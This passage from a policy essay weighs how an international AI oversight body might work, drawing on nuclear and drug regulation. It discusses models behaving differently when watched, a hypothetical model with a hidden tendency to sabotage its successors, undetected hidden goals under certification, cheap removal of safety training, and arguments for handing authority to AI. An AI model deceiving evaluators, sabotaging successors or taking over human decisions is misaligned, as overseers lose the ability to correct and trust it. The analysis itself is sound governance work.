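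Regulation still made plants more expensive, though how much more is disputed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the cost rise between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as supervising workers, but some of that supervision was a response to safety rules. A later project suggests that quicker licensing alone would not have kept costs down. In 2012 the commission approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, four years after the application, under a reformed process that combined both licences. The reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost, mostly because of problems with design and construction.

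When fewer reactors were built, power companies burned coal instead, and the air pollution killed people. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009. The regulator can be blamed for only some of the deaths that more reactors would have prevented, but a commission that considers only reactor accidents will count none of them. An alignment body that considered only AI accidents would similarly overlook patients waiting for a cure.

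| Body | Founded | From proposal to first checks | Strongest power | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | Never | Never began | Ownership of mines and control of plants | Soviet bomb three years after the proposal |
| IAEA | 1957 | 5 years to the first agreement, 17 to the full system | Report violations to the Security Council | Nine nuclear-armed states, and Iraq's programme missed for a decade |
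| OPCW | 1997 | 17 years from serious negotiations | Inspect any site at short notice, never used | All declared weapons destroyed by 2023 |
| ICAO | 1947 | 54 years from the convention to mandatory audits | Audit governments | Death rate per boarding down 97% in about 45 years, from many causes |
| CERN | 1954 | No inspections | None over outsiders | Major discoveries, with no control over rivals |
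| FDA, under the 1962 rules | 1906 | 18 months from bill to law | Refuse or withdraw a drug | Over 1,000 ineffective products found, but fewer new drugs |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1975 | None, as it inherited inspectors | Refuse a licence or shut a plant | Safer but more expensive plants, with few built |

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal came 21 months before its target date for having AI do a significant share of the company's research. The international bodies took much longer than that, and only the American drug law took a comparable time.

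### Does nuclear history apply to AI?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. There are substantial objections to drawing such lessons. Unlike nuclear weapons, which have one purpose, AI has thousands. Governments built the first bombs, but private companies lead in AI. There is also no agreement about AI's danger comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

For inspectors, the most important difference between uranium and AI models is that models can be copied. Removing uranium from a store leaves less behind, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that people could run many models on ordinary computers. No agency could find and recall every copy.

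AI capability is also harder to measure than uranium. An inspector can weigh uranium and determine its enrichment, but an AI model's test results can depend on whether the model is being watched. Rost points out that even full access to the weights and training records does not solve this problem.

Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which could make an agreement on AI less attractive. A country that is sure it can strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, so at some point it can stop building them. AI has no obvious point like that. If being a year ahead always brings a large advantage, countries with equal capabilities will never feel safe for long.

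The usual reply is to regulate the chips instead of the software. Chip production and computing power are concentrated, so in this respect AI is easier to control than nuclear technology was. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Gomes cites figures that put about 90% of the world's AI computing power in the United States and China, so those two governments could bring most of it under inspection if they agreed.

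However, chips do not give off radiation that would help inspectors find them, and inspectors cannot learn anything about a leaked model by counting chips. The reply also depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous data centres. The comparison with nuclear material is therefore useful for preventing someone from training a new model, but of little use for recovering one that has leaked.

Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that a precedent can be instructive because the two cases differ. The failed Baruch Plan is a warning to anyone drafting an agreement that fixes one country's lead in place. The philosopher Toby Ord draws another warning from the wartime bomb project, where Soviet spies obtained important secrets despite extreme security. He argues that a leading AI developer should not count on doing its safety work at the last moment, because its ideas would leak and its rivals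 would be close behind. This is a good objection to relying on a company's lead to provide time for a late pause, an approach Bostrom finds attractive.

Hatz's third use for the analogy is to make radical proposals respectable, since serious people once offered to give up a monopoly on the bomb. This is less persuasive because the offer failed, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution that it is a single case in which one large shock might have changed the outcome.

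Several of the advances in this history followed disasters or near misses: thalidomide, Iraq's bomb programme and the crash near New York. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global AI rules may also need a crisis. But a crisis doesn't guarantee an agreement, and Hiroshima did not produce one. Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan if the first serious loss of control might be permanent, so smaller incidents would have to prompt governments to act. So far, the Medicare breach has led one country, Australia, to announce a regulator.

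## Could the body itself do harm?

Drug and nuclear regulators have harmed people mostly by keeping useful things from them. An alignment body could do the same, but it could also do worse, because whoever decides who may build or use the strongest AI could gain power over much else.

### Power in a few hands

An official who issues licences can favour a friendly company and ruin a hostile one. An inspector who can see what data centres are computing may also be able to see what citizens ask their AI systems. *AI pause will likely backfire* takes this worry furthest, arguing that even a successful worldwide pause would do more harm than good because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny.

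Plan A shows how surveillance could grow out of verification. Each government's auditors would have access to the data centres that run nearly all AI. By one critic's account, the plan caps services that keep no record of conversations at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, and services with a weaker privacy guarantee at 100 million, while up to 100 billion could run with no privacy guarantee. That would leave about 0.1% of the total for private use, in a world where politicians plan campaigns and companies design products with AI. A government could also drop the privacy rules without breaking the main bargain. If Washington started reading Americans' conversations, China would be unlikely to destroy American data centres in response.

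Plan A argues that power would be even more concentrated without a deal, since fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. This is a good argument about companies but a weaker one about governments. An American official who wants somebody's conversations today has to make a company hand them over, but under Plan A the official might already have the equipment to read them.

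Supporters of a slowdown disagree about how far to centralise development. The campaign group PauseAI opposes putting it all in one organisation, which *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* calls a single point of failure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* accepts that its proposed public-private partnership could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. It concedes that this would concentrate power further and recommends oversight by Congress and the courts. That oversight would protect Americans more than anyone else, since a Kenyan company that the partnership turned away, for example, would have no representative in Congress.

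Constitutions deal with this problem by dividing authority, and *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends the same for AI. One office could write the rules, a second could inspect, and a court could settle disputes. An official who wanted to favour a company would then need help from people in the other two bodies.

### Capture by the companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to regulate it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

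AI companies are well placed to do the same, because few people understand frontier models and the companies pay those people extremely well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who would pay the evaluators inside Anthropic. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who works alongside those employees, with the same skills and a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for one of their jobs, and so will have a reason not to upset the people hiring. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. He believes Amodei is sincere but says all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, for instance by making rivals adopt tests it already runs.

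Karpf's main complaint is that monitoring fails without government enforcement, which is an argument for a public body with legal powers. But the same salaries would tempt public inspectors.

Established companies also gain if rules keep newcomers out. Suppose the safety evidence for a licence costs $20 million (an invented figure). That is 4% of the $500 million that one frontier training run cost in early 2026, but it would put a start-up with $30 million out of business. A compute threshold would exempt the start-up at first, but the rule would cover smaller companies each time the regulator lowered the threshold to keep up with better algorithms.

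The companies' request for relief from competition law raises a similar suspicion, because rivals that agree to delay their products look a lot like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bipartisan Senate bill from July 2026 that would let AI companies share information about threats, which is much narrower than letting them agree on a pace. If a public body set the pace, the companies would not need to agree on one.

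A levy fixed by law would fund inspectors with money that no company could withdraw. The law could also bar inspectors from owning shares in the companies they inspect, and from working for them for some years afterwards. Anthropic already says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Gyges points out that accountants follow stricter rules, which would normally treat an auditor as having a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. Such a rule would exclude many of the best candidates in a field this small.

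Rotating inspectors between companies would weaken those ties without excluding anyone. But an inspector may need a year to understand one company's training system, and the body loses that knowledge when the whole team leaves at once. Replacing a third of the team each year would preserve more of it.

### Restrictions on open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a university researcher can study its internal workings, retrain it and publish the results without asking its developer. If the oversight body banned the release of powerful open-weight models, outsiders would have to study weaker ones or ask the companies for access. The companies would then be more likely to capture the body, because fewer independent people could contradict them.

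Gomes argues that restrictions may also move the danger instead of reducing it. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Organisations elsewhere can run a downloaded model on ordinary servers or send their data abroad. If a regulator stops them from running downloaded models and offers no alternative, Gomes expects some of them to turn to unofficial copies and unsupervised foreign providers. One piece of evidence is a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools they had prohibited. But those employees were breaking an office rule, and they might be more careful about breaking a law.

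The case for restricting open weights is that users can easily remove a model's safety training. In research that Gomes cites, this took only ten examples and less than 20 cents. The same attack worked on a closed model, through a service that let customers retrain it, and Gomes concludes that restricting open weights does not address the underlying weakness. But a company can screen what its customers submit or shut the service down, while nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. That is a strong reason to restrict models that could help someone kill thousands of people, but most models could not, and the case for restricting them is weak.

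Gomes would rather have chips record what they run and limit large unregistered jobs. This would do little about older chips or small models on home computers. Another option is for governments to pay for supervised access, so that researchers and poorer countries could use restricted models on monitored computers. Researchers would need the right to publish their findings, or the companies would still decide what the public learned.

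Some campaigners would restrict more than model weights. PauseAI (2024) suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms, using methods similar to those governments use against illegal pornography. This would also hinder safety researchers, because cheaper training lets universities run more experiments.

### Howard's counterproposal

Jeremy Howard's rule would bar the company with the best model from using it for frontier research but let everyone else do so. This would spread power without a licensing office. Howard (2026) also accuses Anthropic of threatening to sabotage others who try to use its top model for such research.

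Suppose company A's model triples the speed of research and company B's doubles it. If each uses its own model, A pulls further ahead. Under Howard's rule, each must use the other's, so B works at triple speed and A at double speed. B eventually overtakes A, and the two swap places while the frontier keeps advancing.

It would also need more enforcement than its simplicity suggests. A company could hide its best model to make a rival appear to be leading, so somebody would have to test unreleased models and check which ones each company used for research. Wide access is also risky. If the best model had a hidden tendency to sabotage its successors, every other developer would be using it, although so many users might also find the fault sooner. A body could reduce the risk by giving access only to developers that met a security standard, but it would then be deciding who gets the strongest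 AI, the power Howard wants to avoid creating.

### Certificates for something nobody can measure

People may be less careful with a product once a regulator has approved it. A hospital that would have tested a new model cautiously may instead connect it directly to patient records.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 new models have a dangerous hidden goal and that tests catch half of them. The regulator rejects five models and certifies 95, of which five are dangerous. The share of dangerous models on the market falls from 10% to about 5%. But customers who trust the certificate may drop their own precautions. If that makes each dangerous model three times as likely to cause a disaster, the expected number of disasters rises by half.

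METR has already had to correct this kind of misplaced trust. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, written before its staff moved into Anthropic's offices, it explained that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

An imperfect outside assessment is still better than the developer's own word, which is usually the alternative. A body can limit the damage by certifying only what it has measured. For example, it could certify that testers spent 400 hours trying to make the model design a virus and failed, but not that the model is aligned, which is more than anyone can currently know. The certificate should also lapse when the developer changes the model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, wants tests that others can repeat. A second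 team could then check the results.

Biased officials can misjudge sound evidence. Plan A describes hypothetical disasters in which the monitors work but regulators defer to the companies, or officials approve a risky system because they want their own project to succeed. If each assessor published a separate risk estimate, one optimistic chief could not hide the others' doubts.

### A pause that never ends

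After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government shut down the country's oldest nuclear reactors for three months. The temporary shutdown became part of a plan to close every reactor, and the last ones closed in 2023.

A pause on AI could last for similar reasons. Voters would blame officials for a catastrophe, but would rarely notice a cure that nobody had discovered. If the pause were worldwide, no country could keep developing AI and show the others what they were missing.

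PauseAI would prevent this by stating in advance that development may resume once it is possible to build provably safe AI. It would also exempt most specialised models. But nobody knows how to prove that a large general-purpose model is safe, and the group accepts in its 2024 proposal that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it would never allow such systems. Supporters may think a permanent ban is right if alignment is impossible, but the public should know that a condition nobody can meet amounts to one.

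With an expiry date, by contrast, the pause ends unless governments renew it. It could end while the danger remains, perhaps because one government refuses to renew. Developers would also prepare for the date, and the compute they had accumulated could make the restart very fast.

Governments could reduce this risk by giving the parts of an agreement different lifetimes. A limit on training might lapse after two years unless they renewed it and published their reasons, while inspections continued for ten. If the limit lapsed, each country could still see what the other was building. The limit could also rise in steps instead of ending all at once.

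### Whose control is "human control"?

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, where refusing to use AI begins to look unethical once it clearly prevents more deaths than people do. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

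Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between AI that governs society, which he opposes, and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Altman's stated position is close to Amodei's, since both have called handing society over to AI "a terrible idea" in nearly the same words.

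The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Some of them fit his distinction. In February he said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which could simply mean tasks like driving. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described, only as a possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That idea fits less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

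Doing tasks also becomes harder to distinguish from governing as more people delegate to AI. A system that chooses which patients one hospital scans first is doing a task, but if every hospital uses the same system, it is in effect setting national health priorities, although no parliament voted for that. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through many such steps. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need shrinks as AI takes over the work.

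In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said many people in the industry share the intuition that something like this is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good.

A body that looked only for rogue models would miss this kind of loss, and could contribute to it. Inspectors with millions of chip-hours to check would use AI to read the records, and busy officials might start to approve whatever it recommended. To prevent that, the body could require a named official to explain each order and have staff recheck a sample of cases without AI. *The Digital Gorilla* suggests expiry dates for any decision-making authority people give to AI, so that somebody has to decide again whether to delegate it.

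"Human control" also leaves open which humans are in control. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed a dictator, Anthropic's board or the US president would be under human control. PauseAI therefore demands democratic control as well as safety, and says a superintelligence is too powerful for any single company or country to control. It does not explain how its proposed agency would put the world's voters in charge.

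### When safeguards conflict

Published reasons are among the best protections against favouritism, because they let outsiders compare how the body treats different companies. But if the body refuses a licence because a model can design a dangerous virus, a full explanation might help somebody make the virus. The body could instead publish its conclusion and show the evidence to a court or parliamentary committee in private. METR took a limited version of this approach in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Its reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and tried to mark the conclusions that depended on non-public evidence.

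Secrecy can also hide information that is merely awkward. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a later Anthropic report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was consistent with the estimate but gave a different impression, and the more precise number seems unlikely to help a terrorist. Somebody other than the company should decide what to remove and have to say whether the reason is public danger or commercial advantage.

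If a company may continue a training run while it appeals an order to stop, the danger continues, but if it must stop first, a mistaken order could leave an expensive data centre idle for weeks. The body could stop the run, hold a hearing within days, and pay compensation if the order turned out to be wrong. Having to pay would also discourage careless orders, though a body with a small budget might then hesitate to issue necessary ones.

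Giving smaller states votes would protect them from a deal between the United States and China, but would make those two powers less willing to join. MIRI's draft treaty lets a majority overrule the two powers. They would more easily accept a double majority, requiring consent from both of them and from most other members. Smaller states could then block a bad rule, but either power could also block a good rule that most members supported.

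Separating the people who assess risk from those who build models removes a conflict of interest. That conflict would be most serious in a joint international project whose managers wanted it to succeed. But a body that doesn't build anything may miss new dangers, as Oppenheimer's group feared in 1946. An AI inspectorate could address both concerns if it had enough compute to run proper safety experiments on developers' models, but was barred by law from training a frontier model itself.
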